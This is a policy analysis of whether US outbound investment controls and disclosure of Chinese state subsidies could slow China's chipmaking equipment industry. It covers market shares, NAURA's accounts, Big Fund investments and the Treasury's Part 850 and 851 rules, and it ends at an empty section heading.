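# Investment controls and subsidy disclosure as ways to slow China's chipmaking equipment industry

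## Chipmaking equipment and the two proposals to slow China's progress

Chipmaking equipment turns blank silicon wafers into finished chips. Firms in the United States, Japan and the Netherlands build most of it, and no fab (a factory that makes chips) can run without it. China is paying to create its own equipment makers. The United States and its allies have responded mainly with export controls, which restrict the sale of goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. The policy debate includes two further proposals. The first is to restrict investment in Chinese chip firms so that foreign money does not help fund China's effort. The second is subsidy disclosure, which means publishing how much support the Chinese state gives its equipment makers, and in what form, in the hope that publicity leads to smaller or less effective subsidies.

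### What the machines do and who makes them

A chip is a stack of patterned layers, which a fab builds by repeating the same few operations on a wafer. A deposition machine coats the wafer with a thin film. A lithography machine then prints the circuit pattern by shining light through a patterned plate, called a mask, onto a light-sensitive coating. An etching machine cuts that pattern into the film underneath, and a cleaning machine strips off the remaining coating. Ion implanters shoot charged atoms into the silicon to change how it conducts. Polishing machines flatten the surface before the next layer goes on, a step called chemical mechanical planarization (CMP). Inspection and metrology machines look for defects and check that features are the right size. An advanced chip takes more than 1,000 steps, according to ECNS's *China narrows semiconductor equipment gap* (2026). All these machines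 are front-end equipment, meaning they work on the wafer until its circuits are complete. Other machines test and package the chips.

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), in *Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Export Controls*, estimates that equipment makes up 70 to 80 percent of the $10–20 billion cost of a new fab. The world market for this equipment was $136.2 billion in 2025, according to TechInsights' *Top IC Manufacturing Equipment Suppliers in 2025*. Five firms dominate the market: ASML of the Netherlands in lithography, Applied Materials and Lam Research of the United States in deposition and etching, Tokyo Electron of Japan across several steps, and the American firm KLA in inspection.

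China is furthest behind in lithography. Older lithography machines use deep ultraviolet light (DUV). The best of these are immersion machines, which hold a layer of water between the lens and the wafer to focus the light more finely. The newest machines use extreme ultraviolet light (EUV), which has a far shorter wavelength, and only ASML makes them commercially. Low, Turner and Dean (2026), in *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, report that one EUV machine has more than 100,000 components and that ASML relies on 5,100 suppliers. A fab without EUV can still make fairly advanced chips on immersion machines by exposing the same layer several times. This technique, called multipatterning, can produce chips of the generation the industry labels 7 nanometres (smaller numbers mean newer and denser chips). It is slower and costlier, and more of the chips come out faulty.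 TSMC, the leading Taiwanese chipmaker, began 7-nanometre production in 2018 and now makes 2-nanometre chips.

### Why governments care

Training and running AI models takes enormous numbers of advanced chips, and a country that cannot buy the chips needs the machines to make them. Khan and Flynn (2020) argued in *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips* that this gives the United States, Japan and the Netherlands unusual leverage. If all three refused to sell the equipment, China would find it nearly impossible to develop or maintain advanced fabs for the foreseeable future. *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains*, from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research organisation at Georgetown University, warns that China could use its own supply of state-of-the-art chips to build AI for destabilising military uses or for surveillance.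 It also warns that subsidised Chinese chipmakers could push American and allied ones out of a market that has room for only a few firms at the leading edge.

Much of this leverage is already in use. The Dutch government has blocked EUV sales to China since 2019, at American urging, and the United States widened its own equipment controls in October 2022. IAPS expects China to produce only 1 to 2 percent as many AI chips as American companies in 2026, and attributes this largely to the controls. How long this gap lasts depends on how fast Chinese equipment makers improve.

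### Where Chinese equipment makers stand

Two CSET analyses provide the most systematic figures on revenue by type of machine. *Inside Beijing's Chipmaking Offensive* (2025) covers 2019 to 2024, and Dohmen and Feldgoise (2026) update it in *Inside Beijing's Chipmaking Offensive, One Year On*.

| Type of machine | Leading suppliers by country, 2024 | Change in China's world share, 2019–2024 | China's world share, 2025 |
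|---|---|---|---|
| CMP (polishing) | United States 60% | +8 points | 12.6% |
| Etching and cleaning | United States 59%, Japan 29% (dry etching only) | +6 points | 10.2% |
| Deposition | United States 61%, Japan 15%, Netherlands 11% | +6 points | 9.8% |
| Lithography | Netherlands 79%, Japan 17% | about 0 | 0.2% |

A few firms account for most of the gains. Hwatsing supplied nearly all the growth in polishing machines, NAURA and AMEC led in etching, and those two and Piotech led in deposition. The largest gain of 2025 was in ion implanters, where China's market share rose 2.8 percentage points after falling over the previous five years. Chinese firms lost share in packaging and test equipment in 2025, although in 2024 they had held 69 percent of the market for one group of simple test machines. Progress also varies within categories. In atomic layer deposition, which lays down films one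 layer of atoms at a time and is required for the most advanced chips, China held less than 1 percent of the market in 2024.

CSET warns that market share is a lagging indicator and a poor guide to what any one company can build. Still, Chinese firms have also risen in the sales rankings. ECNS reports, based on partly estimated data, that NAURA was the world's fifth-largest equipment maker by 2025 sales, AMEC was thirteenth, and the lithography firm Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE) was twentieth. In 2022, only one Chinese firm was in the top twenty.

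Chinese toolmakers' market shares look much larger inside China. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* cites the Chinese industry association's figure that domestic machines made up 35 percent of Chinese fabs' purchases in 2025, with more than 40 percent in etching and deposition, 25 percent in metrology and 18 percent in lithography. Wang (2026), in *Chinese chip tools reach 35% of equipment installed at local fabs*, gives the same total, up from about 25 percent a year earlier. Financial News' *China Places Three Firms in Global Top 20 Semiconductor Equipment Makers* (2026) reports a lower Nikkei estimate of 20 to 30 percent.

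The lithography figure, at least, is very unlikely to be a share of spending. China accounted for about a third of ASML's system sales in 2025. If Chinese makers had received 18 percent of what Chinese fabs spent on lithography, they would have held roughly 5 percent of the world market, but CSET puts their share at 0.2 percent. The association may be counting machines, so that a cheap lithography machine for packaging counts as much as an ASML scanner, or it may include firms whose sales are missing from CSET's data. Either way, the domestic percentages are a weak measure of how far China has caught up.

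China did make progress in lithography in 2026. In July, Reuters identified the state-owned company Shanghai Aishengna as the maker of China's first home-grown immersion machines to enter production (*China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools*, carried by The Standard). The reported plan is for about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, compared with the roughly 130 that ASML deploys in a typical year. Reuters' source expected the Chinese machine to need more testing and said it was far from matching ASML's models. Tom's Hardware adds that the first units will go to fabs for validation, not volume production.

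EUV is further off. A Chinese prototype generates EUV light but had not exposed a wafer by August 2026. One Chinese research group has reached about 100 watts of EUV light, compared with about 600 from ASML's production sources. In October the startup Langdao Silex showed a light source and promised to commercialise it within three to five years. But the experts Jo (2026) interviewed for *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* doubted that China could build a viable EUV machine within a decade. One of them recalled that an earlier Chinese DUV machine had attracted attention, but he had heard nothing since about its use in mass production.

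Forecasts for lithography differ by ten years or more, partly because they concern different events. Beijing aims to produce chips with its EUV machine by 2028, and Triolo (2026), in *Innovation under Pressure*, thinks a working machine could come before 2030, though he calls his best case speculative. Low, Turner and Dean forecast when fabs will use Chinese machines for large-scale commercial production. Using ASML's history as the base rate, they estimate the late 2030s for EUV and the mid-2030s for immersion DUV. Both views could be right, since ASML shipped its first EUV tools in 2006 but commercial production on its machines began only in 2019. The July report on immersion machines appeared after their forecast, but a handful of units under validation is well short of large-scale commercial production.

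### The 2021 report and its five accelerants

The idea of studying and publicising Chinese equipment subsidies comes from a CSET report by Hunt, Khan and Peterson (2021), *China's Progress in Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment*. They found that China's industry had serious weaknesses in almost every type of machine, above all in lithography, metrology and inspection. They also thought that China could catch up, given its resources and political will, and that how soon it did so would depend on its access to five "accelerants".

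Equipment makers buy many complex parts, such as light sources and optics, from outside suppliers and cannot build their machines without them. Tom's Hardware reports that Aishengna's machines still need many critical components from Japan, and that supply delays have held 2026 output to about five machines. SMEE claims that more than 90 percent of the key components in its front-end systems are now domestic, according to DIGITIMES's *China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing* (2026). Such percentages deserve caution because they depend on what a company counts as a key component, and a machine does not work without the last tenth of those components.

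**Government subsidies.** Hunt, Khan and Peterson expected billions of dollars in subsidies over the following five years, probably more than the young industry could absorb efficiently. This matters for both proposals, because if firms can't spend their last billion well, losing it would do them little harm. The industry has since grown and can surely use more money than it could then. NAURA's revenue rose from 6.05 billion yuan in 2020 to 27.14 billion (about $4 billion) in just the first three quarters of 2025. But there are still signs of excess. In Yicai Global's *China’s Chipmaking Equipment Industry Faces Shake-Out After Players Multiply, Insiders Say*, the secretary-general of a Chinese equipment association describes dozens of domestic firms covering every process with products that hardly differ.

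**Explicit knowledge** is knowledge that someone can write down or learn by examining a machine. Chinese firms can gain it by taking foreign equipment apart or stealing designs.

Some of the know-how is tacit, and only experienced engineers have it. Hunt, Khan and Peterson estimated that about 1,100 Chinese nationals worked at equipment makers outside China. Few returned to China, but those who did often took top jobs. Lin Nan, who leads one of the Chinese teams working on an EUV light source, worked at ASML from 2015 to 2021.

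**Collaboration with fabs.** A new machine becomes good enough for mass production only after years of trials in a working fab, whose engineers report what goes wrong. In 2021 Chinese equipment makers struggled to find fabs willing to run these trials, since a fab that could buy from Applied Materials had little reason to lose output by testing an inferior machine.

Collaboration has changed the most of the five. Triolo describes NAURA and AMEC replacing American suppliers at the memory-chip maker YMTC and elsewhere, and learning from production there. He also reports unwritten official guidance that domestic machines should make up half of the equipment in new capacity. American export controls gave fabs a reason to cooperate, although CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* finds no simple relationship between the controls and China's rate of progress. The change is less complete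 at the leading edge, where TrendForce's *China Semicon Equipment* (2026) still names the lack of a deep feedback loop with fabs as the critical barrier to qualifying Chinese machines for advanced chips.

### What the report recommended

Most of Hunt, Khan and Peterson's recommendations concern export controls on components, advanced equipment and technical data. Two others are relevant to the proposals here. On investment, they recommend in their summary that the United States keep screening foreign investments in equipment makers and work with its allies to harmonise the practice. This inward investment screening is meant to stop Chinese firms from buying foreign equipment makers and taking their knowledge back to China. It is easy to confuse with restrictions on investment into China, which became US law only later.

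Inward screening is meant for deals like the 2016 purchase of Mattson Technology, an American maker of dry stripping machines, by the state-backed Chinese investor Beijing E-Town. These machines remove leftover coating from the wafer. By 2024 Mattson was the world's leading supplier of them, and China's share of the market had reached 35 percent, level with Japan's. The market is small, at about $300 million a year compared with $18.5 billion for dry etching, but the purchase gave China a position in it that would have taken years to build. A ban on American investment in Chinese firms would not have prevented the deal, because the investor was Chinese and the company was American.

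Hunt, Khan and Peterson recommend that the United States "further study and promote transparency" about Chinese subsidies for equipment makers. If some subsidies break World Trade Organization (WTO) rules, they suggest, Washington can consider challenging them at the WTO. They also suggest that, "at a minimum", the United States and its allies can consider easing export controls if China reduces its subsidies. This bargain requires a reliable count of the subsidies, because without one outsiders cannot tell whether China has kept its side.

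The bargain also has a drawback that isn't weighed in the summary. The same authors want export controls to keep components and advanced machines out of Chinese hands, so easing the controls would restore some of China's access to them in exchange for a cut in subsidies. Whether that slows China on balance depends on how much subsidies contribute to its progress compared with foreign parts and machines.

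### The two causal chains

Each proposal rests on a sequence of effects, and each sequence can fail at any step.

- **Investment controls.** Governments forbid or discourage their own investors from funding Chinese equipment makers. Those firms then have less money, or lose the contacts and advice that came with it. They develop new machines more slowly. The chain breaks if foreign investors supplied little in the first place, or if the Chinese state or domestic investors make up the loss.
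- **Subsidy disclosure.** Someone publishes who received how much, from whom and for what. Foreign governments use the information in a WTO case, in tariffs or in a bargain over export controls. Beijing then cuts the subsidies, or has to give them in ways that work less well, and the equipment makers progress more slowly. The chain breaks if the facts were already known, if nobody acts on them, or if Beijing accepts the penalty and goes on paying.

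Both chains end with the claim that less money would mean slower progress. The 2021 remark about absorption is relevant here because an industry with more money than it can spend well could lose some of it without slowing down.

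## Where Chinese equipment makers get their money

A Chinese equipment maker can pay for its research out of sales, state grants, tax breaks or bank loans. It can also sell new shares to the state, to private Chinese investors or to foreigners. Investment controls can affect only the money from foreign share buyers, while subsidy disclosure concerns money from the state. NAURA, China's largest equipment maker, publishes enough to compare most of these sources within one company. Figures for the whole industry are rougher and cover only shares, grants and tax breaks.

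### NAURA's accounts for 2025

The figures in this table come from 大信会计师事务所's *审计报告* (2026), the auditor's report on NAURA's accounts.

| Billion yuan | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 30.07 | 39.35 |
| Research spending | 5.98 | 7.95 |
| Net profit | 5.62 | 5.52 |
| Grants recognised as income | 1.01 | 1.21 |
| Grants received in cash | 2.46 | 0.60 |
| Tax refunds received | 0.72 | 0.74 |
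| Cash flow from operations | 1.55 | 2.13 |
| Money from new shares | 1.28 | 0.49 |
| Long-term bank loans at year end | 5.99 | 14.33 |
| Cash at year end | 12.40 | 17.34 |

**Sales** are by far the largest source of money. NAURA's revenue in 2025 was about $5.6 billion, and its gross profit was 15.8 billion yuan, twice what it spent on research. Some of its revenue comes from products other than chipmaking equipment. Electronic components made up about 7 percent in 2025, and industry contacts told CSIS in 2024 that solar and battery equipment made up about 18 percent.

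Some of the sales revenue is state money too. Beijing Electronics Holding, the city-owned group that controls NAURA, bought 1.18 billion yuan of equipment and parts from NAURA in 2025 through its companies. That was about 3 percent of NAURA's sales, according to NAURA's annual report summary (北方华创, 2026). More state money probably arrives through fabs, because state investors buy shares in fabs that then order machines. In June 2026 the Big Fund, China's national semiconductor investment fund, became the third-largest shareholder of SMIC, the country's largest contract chipmaker (Cao, 2026).

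**Grants** look modest next to sales. NAURA recognised 1.21 billion yuan of grants in 2025, equal to 3 percent of its revenue and 15 percent of its research spending. Recognised grants are those the company counted as income that year, and the cash may have come much earlier. NAURA received far more than it recognised in 2024 and far less in 2025. At the end of 2025 it still had 5.92 billion yuan of grants on its books that it had not yet counted as income, nearly all of them tied to long-lived assets.

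Most of the recognised grants also seem to be routine. NAURA classed only 0.20 billion yuan as one-off. The rest falls under an accounting category for support that follows fixed standards, is closely tied to normal business and has a lasting effect on profit.

**Tax breaks** are similar in size. NAURA pays the 15 percent income tax rate for approved high-tech companies instead of China's standard 25 percent. The lower rate saved it roughly 0.58 billion yuan on a pre-tax profit of 5.85 billion. An extra deduction for research spending saved another 0.44 billion. After other adjustments, NAURA's income tax came to 7.5 percent of its profit.

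Some of the grants NAURA reported were probably refunded tax. In 2025 it booked 0.85 billion yuan of grants directly as income but received only 0.60 billion in cash from grants. Adding recognised grants to tax refunds would therefore probably count some money twice, which using cash receipts for both avoids. Cash grants, refunds and the two income-tax savings total about 2.4 billion yuan, or 30 percent of research spending. Part of the refunds may be ordinary repayments that any company would get, in which case the support is smaller.

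**Bank loans** were the fastest-growing source. NAURA's long-term borrowing more than doubled in a year. Nearly all of it is unsecured, at interest rates between 1.75 and 2.80 percent. In April 2026 the board approved up to 13 billion yuan of additional net borrowing for the year, subject to a shareholder vote. NAURA also raised cash by selling securities backed by 3.25 billion yuan of unpaid customer bills. The loans contain a subsidy if a lender without state ties would have charged more.

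**New shares** brought in very little in 2025, and nearly all of that came from employees who exercised stock options. NAURA took in almost twenty times as much from new loans.

### Share investment across the industry

NAURA is large and profitable, so it is a poor guide to how younger companies are funded. A firm with no finished product has no sales and little to offer a bank, so it depends on investors. In 2025 Arrian Ebrahimi, a law student at Georgetown University, published an estimate of how much money investors and the state provided to the industry from 2021 to 2023. The private and foreign rows below follow from his totals by subtraction.

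| Billion dollars | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total share investment | 6.27 | 1.57 | 2.86 |
| Government part | 3.26 | 0.89 | 1.78 |
| Private and foreign part | 3.01 | 0.68 | 1.08 |
| Private and foreign part, as share of total | 48% | 43% | 38% |
| Grants and tax credits | 0.87 | 0.28 | 0.50 |

The government part consists of purchases by the Big Fund and state-owned enterprises, including state banks. Ebrahimi tried to count only money paid for newly issued shares, because a company gets nothing when an investor buys existing shares from another shareholder.

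His sample for share investment includes 22 firms, made up of those known to have received money from the first two phases of the Big Fund and the Chinese leaders in several types of machine. For listed firms, he took the ten largest shareholders in each quarter and calculated how each holding had changed. He then used the number of new shares each firm issued that year to estimate how much new money those shareholders had supplied. For unlisted firms, he relied on press reports of funding rounds.

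He estimated grants and tax credits differently, with a partly different list of companies. He measured tax credits as the gap between the tax a company owes under the statutory rules and the tax it actually pays. Listed firms publish the figures he needed. For each unlisted firm, he looked for one published number, such as revenue or operating profit, and estimated the rest from the average ratios at listed firms. For example, he found a report that the lithography firm SMEE made an operating profit of 1.2 billion yuan in 2022, and multiplied this by the listed firms' average ratio of tax owed to operating profit to estimate SMEE's tax before credits. Some results for single companies were negative, and he trusts the method only for totals.

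The estimate has several weak points:

- **Missing companies.** Ebrahimi could not find enough data to include SMEE in the share totals. SiCarrier, an equipment maker backed by the technology company Huawei, is absent altogether. The figures therefore reveal very little about lithography.
- **Companies that don't belong.** The share sample includes Tianshui Huatian, which packages chips and does not build machines. This inflates the totals.
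- **Small investors.** Following the ten largest shareholders misses everyone else who buys new shares, which probably understates the private and foreign part.
- **Timing of taxes.** A company can pay less tax this year because it will pay more later. Ebrahimi acknowledges that he made no correction for this. The difference can also run the other way: NAURA's tax bill for 2025 was 0.26 billion yuan higher than the tax expense in its accounts.
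- **Uncertain grants.** He gives NAURA's subsidies for 2022 as 121.7 million yuan, but the company recognised more than eight times that in 2024. Either the grants grew very fast or he counted a narrower item.

The yearly swings are also hard to interpret, because companies issue shares rarely and in large amounts. CSIS reports that NAURA alone received $1.3 billion in state support in 2021, which would be almost a third of the government money in Ebrahimi's figures for that year. Ebrahimi suggests that government money fell in 2022 because pandemic costs left local governments and their enterprises short of cash, but a few large share issues in 2021 could explain much of the drop.

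The ratio of share purchases to grants and tax credits is probably more reliable than the totals. Each year the government put three to four times as much into shares as into grants and tax credits. A share purchase is a subsidy only if its terms are better than the market's, but counting only grants and tax credits would leave out the largest direct flow of state money in these data.

Ebrahimi also tested whether state investors act together. If Beijing directed them all, state-owned enterprises might be expected to buy into a company soon after the Big Fund did. In two of the three years, their share of investment fell in the three months after a Big Fund purchase, and in the other it rose. At AMEC, state-owned shareholders all moved in the same direction in only 4 of 11 such periods. These results do not rule out central direction, since Beijing could tell different enterprises to do different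 things. But they make it less likely that Beijing could reduce state investment just by giving an order to one fund.

### The Big Fund

The Big Fund is the best-known state investor, but not the largest in Ebrahimi's data. It made $0.65 billion of the government's share purchases in 2021, while state-owned enterprises made $2.61 billion.

The fund was an early example of a government guidance fund, a state-sponsored fund that buys shares in favoured industries and is also supposed to earn a return. American Affairs' *Guiding Finance* traces its origin to a 2014 government plan for the chip industry. Edward Snowden's disclosures about American spying had persuaded Chinese technology executives that relying on American technology was a security risk. In a typical guidance fund, a government body puts in the first money, a manager picks the investments, and state-owned enterprises and state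 banks supply most of the rest. The sponsor may agree to absorb the first losses or to buy out the other investors at a set price. These guarantees let the fund take risks that a private investor would refuse or would accept only for a higher return.

| Phase | Started | Size | Finance ministry's stake | Money for equipment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 2014 | 139 billion yuan | 36.5% | 6% of investment (with materials) |
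| II | 2019 | About 200 billion yuan | 11.0% | 10% of the 79 billion yuan announced by March 2022 (with materials) |
| III | 2024 | 344 billion yuan | 17% | One reported purchase by August 2026, of up to 0.45 billion yuan |

Phases I and II of China's Big Fund mostly paid for fabs. Chip manufacturing got 67 percent of the first phase, according to Ebrahimi. TrendForce's *China's Big Fund Phase III Pivot* (2026) lists $1.5 billion for SMIC as the second phase's largest single investment, along with large stakes in the memory-chip makers YMTC and CXMT. Both phases also invested in equipment makers. The first bought stakes in NAURA and AMEC, and the second was still backing equipment makers in January 2025, when DigiTimes reported an investment in Nanjing ZhongAn Semiconductor Equipment.

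Based on these percentages, each phase provided about 8 billion yuan for equipment and materials, counting the second only up to March 2022. Together they provided about 16 billion yuan for the two industries over nearly eight years, slightly more than NAURA alone owed its banks at the end of 2025.

Phase III of China's Big Fund is slightly larger than the first two phases combined. Fortune (2024) reported that state banks and investment firms linked to local governments joined the finance ministry in funding it. The ministry's share is 60 billion yuan, according to Taipei Times (2024), and the next-largest shareholder is an arm of the state-owned China Development Bank. The fund gives its money to smaller funds, which choose the companies. The one for equipment and materials, Guotou Jixin, has 71 billion yuan in capital, according to TrendForce's *China’s “Big Fund III” Invested RMB 450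 Million in Semiconductor Equipment* (2025).

Guotou Jixin has been slow to spend its money. Trivium China's *The Big Fund III to make first investment in toolmaker* (2025) noted that Phase III made its first investment in a company only in September 2025, sixteen months after its launch. Guotou Jixin agreed to put up to 450 million yuan, about 0.6 percent of its capital, into a subsidiary of the deposition firm Piotech. The subsidiary makes machines that bond and stack chips for high-bandwidth memory, and these are closer to packaging equipment than to front-end equipment.

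TrendForce names three other companies in Guotou Jixin's portfolio: AKM Meadville, Quartecs and Nantong Crystal. Nantong Crystal is a materials supplier. It makes the quartz for lithography masks, and the fund took a 25 percent stake, according to DQ India's *China’s Big Fund Phase III invests in lithographic material related company*. In its August 2026 survey, TrendForce calls equipment and materials the most active part of Phase III, but the only equipment maker it names is still Piotech's subsidiary. Some purchases may not be public yet, but the fund's headline size is still a very poor guide to how much equipment makers have received.

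Meanwhile, the Big Fund's first phase is selling shares. In November 2025 it planned to sell up to 3 percent of Piotech, worth about 2.6 billion yuan, according to Yicai's *China’s Big Fund Plans USD421 Million Sell-Off in Chip Firms Piotech, Yandong*. That is almost six times what Phase III promised Piotech's subsidiary. More sales followed in early 2026, which Caixin's *China’s ‘Big Fund’ Trims Chip Stakes as Early Investments Mature* (2026) attributes to earlier phases reaching the point where they cash out. The sales take no money from the companies, because other investors buy the existing shares, but they suggest that the Big Fund no longer thinks its most successful equipment makers need it as a shareholder.

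### Local funds, state banks and private Chinese investors

Other state investors are adding money as the Big Fund's first phase withdraws. City News Service's *China Industrial Support Turns to Equity Investment From Cash Splash* describes a general move from grants to share purchases, a model city governments tried first. Shanghai has its own 6 billion yuan chip fund, and Shenzhen and Wuhan announced new industrial funds in mid-2026. The state insurer China Life committed nearly 5 billion yuan to a new chip fund in June.

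These funds can invest across the chip industry or beyond it, so their size is a poor measure of how much money equipment makers get. An arm of China Construction Bank and a Shanghai state investor set up a fund specifically for chipmaking equipment. It started with 5.7 billion yuan for mergers and acquisitions, according to GMT8 Press' *The first national AIC industry merger and acquisition fund was unveiled* (2026). State banks thus provide the industry with equity as well as loans.

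Private Chinese money is harder to trace. Some of it comes through the stock market, where companies raise money when they first list and can later issue more shares. The largest recent listing was by CXMT, a customer of the equipment makers, which raised $8.6 billion in Shanghai in mid-2026 and needs machines to expand production.

Huawei may be a large private source of funding. Ebrahimi did not find it among the main shareholders of any listed equipment maker he studied, and he infers that it invests almost entirely in firms such as SiCarrier. Neither his figures nor CSIS's data on research spending include this money.

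Equipment makers have also become investors. AMEC joined the chipmaker Hua Hong and others in a 1.39 billion yuan fund for unlisted companies, according to City News Service's *Semiconductor Giants Join Forces in US$191m Chip Investment Fund*. Avcioglu (2026) reports in *Chinese chip firms launch $577M fund to boost tech race* that an AMEC affiliate also holds 7.7 percent, or about 300 million yuan, of a 3.91 billion yuan research fund led by CXMT. These investments suggest that AMEC is not desperate for cash.

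### Foreign investors

Ebrahimi counted foreign investors together with private Chinese ones, so his figures give only a rough upper limit on the foreign share of equity investment: 48 percent in 2021, 43 percent in 2022 and 38 percent in 2023. The true share is probably far lower, because the category includes every private Chinese fund, company and individual he counted. The limit is rough because his method misses small shareholders, some of whom are foreign. Foreign investment made up an even smaller share of all the money these companies had to spend, which also included sales revenue and loans.

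The foreign role in funding Chinese equipment makers is easy to overstate, as NAURA shows. Its second-largest shareholder, with 13.75 percent, is a Hong Kong clearing company that holds shares for investors who trade through Hong Kong, many of them presumably foreign. These investors trade existing shares, and in 2025 NAURA raised almost nothing from new shares except from its own staff. A ban on such purchases would have cost the company almost no cash that year.

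It might have had a smaller, indirect effect. Greater demand for a company's shares raises their price, which makes stock options more valuable to employees. NAURA recorded about 980 million yuan in costs for its option plans in 2025, mostly for core technical staff. If foreign investors had to sell, NAURA might need to pay its engineers more in cash, unless Chinese buyers kept the share price up.

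Foreign money can matter much more to a young company, and AMEC had foreign backers in its early years. Ebrahimi's figures start too late to cover those years.

### Whether money is scarce

In their 2021 CSET report, Hunt, Khan and Peterson correctly expected Chinese equipment makers to receive billions of dollars in subsidies. Ebrahimi estimates that state share purchases, grants and tax credits totaled about $7.6 billion from 2021 to 2023, although some of the share purchases may have been on market terms. The three also doubted that the industry could absorb so much money, which is harder to test because company accounts don't show how well the money was spent.

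NAURA, at least, was not short of money in 2025. It borrowed 7.2 billion yuan more than it repaid, and its cash rose by 4.8 billion. Its year-end cash would have covered more than two years of research spending. It also paid 0.57 billion yuan in dividends and spent 3.14 billion on a controlling stake in Kingsemi, which makes machines that coat wafers before lithography.

Share investment fell by 75 percent in 2022, by Ebrahimi's count. CSIS found that research spending at the eight largest listed equipment makers still grew quickly in the following years, though at a somewhat slower rate, which suggests that research did not depend closely on new share money. The firms had probably saved some of what they raised in 2021, so this shows that they could survive a bad year or two, but it doesn't show that they could do without investors permanently.

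CSIS suggests that the slowdown may have come about because Chinese firms were already close to the limit of the funding they could use productively by 2022. That would support Hunt, Khan and Peterson, but CSIS presents it only as plausible. It says fabs may also have bought fewer Chinese machines because they were stockpiling foreign ones. The economist Douglas Fuller, quoted in American Affairs, argues more broadly that China has too much industrial investment and gives it to inefficient state-owned firms. If he is right, a cut in funding could even help the industry, provided that the weakest firms lost their money first.

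There is also evidence that growing firms need outside money. An equipment maker that grows by 30 percent a year has to pay for many machines before its customers pay for them. NAURA's operations brought in 2.13 billion yuan of cash in 2025, slightly less than the 2.26 billion it spent on plant, equipment and other long-term assets. A further 5 billion yuan went into its stock of parts and machines, which was worth 28.6 billion yuan by the end of the year, more than the cost of everything it had sold that year.

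If NAURA had received no new loans in 2025 and had spent the same amount on everything else, it would have ended the year with just under 8 billion yuan in cash instead of 17.3 billion. That would still cover about a year of research spending, but a second year without new loans would have forced NAURA to cut spending. It could have started with acquisitions and dividends. So NAURA could keep up its research if it lost a small source of funds, but not if it went without bank loans for long.

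NAURA can get money cheaply whenever it wants more, and it has found uses for that money. Its research spending rose by a third in 2025, though perhaps not all of it was spent well. The claim that the industry has more money than it can use is therefore too strong for the leading firms today.

This may not hold for smaller firms. Kingsemi lost 220 million yuan in the six months after NAURA took control of it, and a company in that position would find it harder to borrow on its own. Lithography firms probably have the greatest need for patient investors, because they may work for many years before selling an advanced machine. SMEE and SiCarrier publish too little for outsiders to tell whether they are short of money.

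## What the rules on investment in Chinese chip firms forbid

Since January 2025 the United States has forbidden its investors to buy into private Chinese companies that make front-end chipmaking equipment, though they may still buy shares in listed ones. The ban therefore falls mainly on young companies, which depend most on investors. In October 2026 the Treasury proposed rules that would also ban investment in companies that supply parts for DUV lithography machines, and would require investors to report deals with makers of test equipment and ordinary packaging equipment.

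### From executive order to statute

President Biden began the programme on 9 August 2023 with Executive Order 14105. The order declared a national emergency over China's pursuit of technologies with military, intelligence or surveillance uses. It directed the Treasury to regulate American investment in three of them: semiconductors, quantum technology and AI. It also set up a class of prohibited transactions, which investors may not make, and a class of notifiable transactions, which they may make but must report to the Treasury.

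The U.S. Treasury Department issued final rules in October 2024, after two rounds of public comment. The rules, which lawyers call Part 850 after their place in the federal code, took effect on 2 January 2025 and still apply. In *Provisions Pertaining to U.S. Investments in Certain National Security Technologies and Products*, the Treasury argued that American investors often give a company more than money. They may also bring management advice, contacts and access to markets, and a well-known backer makes it easier to raise more money elsewhere. For this reason, the rules are strict about venture capital and lenient about stock-market trading.

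Congress put the programme into law on 18 December 2025 with the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act (COINS Act), part of the annual defence bill. Until then the programme had relied on emergency powers, and a president could have ended it by revoking the order. The Act added two sectors, supercomputing and hypersonic systems, and extended the programme to five countries besides China. It gave the Treasury 450 days, until 13 March 2027, to write new rules.

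The Treasury published its draft, called Part 851, on 22 October 2026 and is taking comments until 7 December. Part 850 stays in force until the new rules take effect, on a date the Treasury has not yet set. The largest changes concern industries other than chips. The draft would ban investment in any Chinese developer of AI, which it calls "super intelligence", and in much of Chinese biotechnology.

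### Who is bound and which deals count

The rules bind "US persons", meaning American citizens and permanent residents anywhere in the world, companies organised under US law, and anyone in the United States. A foreign subsidiary is not a US person, but its American parent must take all reasonable steps to stop it making prohibited investments and must report its notifiable ones. Dechert's *The Outbound Investment Net Widens* (2026) explains that the rules treat a fund's investment adviser as its parent. A Cayman Islands fund advised by a Californian firm therefore cannot make investments that are prohibited for the firm itself.

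Americans who work for foreign investors have duties as well. A US citizen on the investment committee of a Singaporean fund may not approve a deal that would be illegal for an American fund. Under the proposal, Americans in such positions would also have to report any notifiable deal they direct. To avoid this, according to Dechert, they would have to stay out of recommendations, negotiations and relevant work on the deal documents, as well as abstain from the final vote.

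The target must have certain ties to China, which includes Hong Kong and Macau. Part 850 covers companies that have their headquarters or main place of business there, as well as companies elsewhere that are at least half Chinese-owned. The proposal would add companies whose management a Chinese person or government body can direct through votes, a contract or other means. Where a company does most of its business would also count, even if its headquarters is elsewhere. Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* (2026) links these changes to Manus, a Chinese AI start-up that moved to Singapore. The Treasury had struggled to justify its review of an American venture firm's investment in Manus.

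Akin's *Treasury Proposes To Significantly Expand Prohibitions On US Outbound Investment* (2026) lists the kinds of deal that Part 850 covers:

- buying shares in a covered company, or rights that can turn into shares
- lending to it, if the loan can convert into shares or gives the lender rights like those of a shareholder
- building or expanding a business in China that will do covered work
- forming a joint venture for such work
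- joining a foreign investment fund as a limited partner (an investor who supplies money but does not run the fund), if the fund is likely to buy into covered companies

Ordinary bank loans are not on this list, so these rules would not stop an American bank from lending to NAURA, which borrows heavily. Contracts for licensing, consulting and procurement also generally fall outside the programme, according to the National Law Review's *US Treasury's COINS Act Proposal Would Broaden AI Investment Prohibitions* (2026). An American could therefore sell management advice to a Chinese equipment maker without investing in it, though export controls might still forbid some of the work.

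Investors have to decide for themselves whether a deal is legal. They must make a "reasonable and diligent inquiry" into the target, and the Treasury can hold them responsible for facts they should have found. Under inward investment screening, by contrast, a foreign buyer can get clearance before a purchase. The proposal would let investors ask the Treasury about a deal that might be prohibited, but only once they have put the main terms into a binding document. The Treasury would not have to reply, and a favourable answer would not protect the investor from a later penalty.

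### What the exceptions let through

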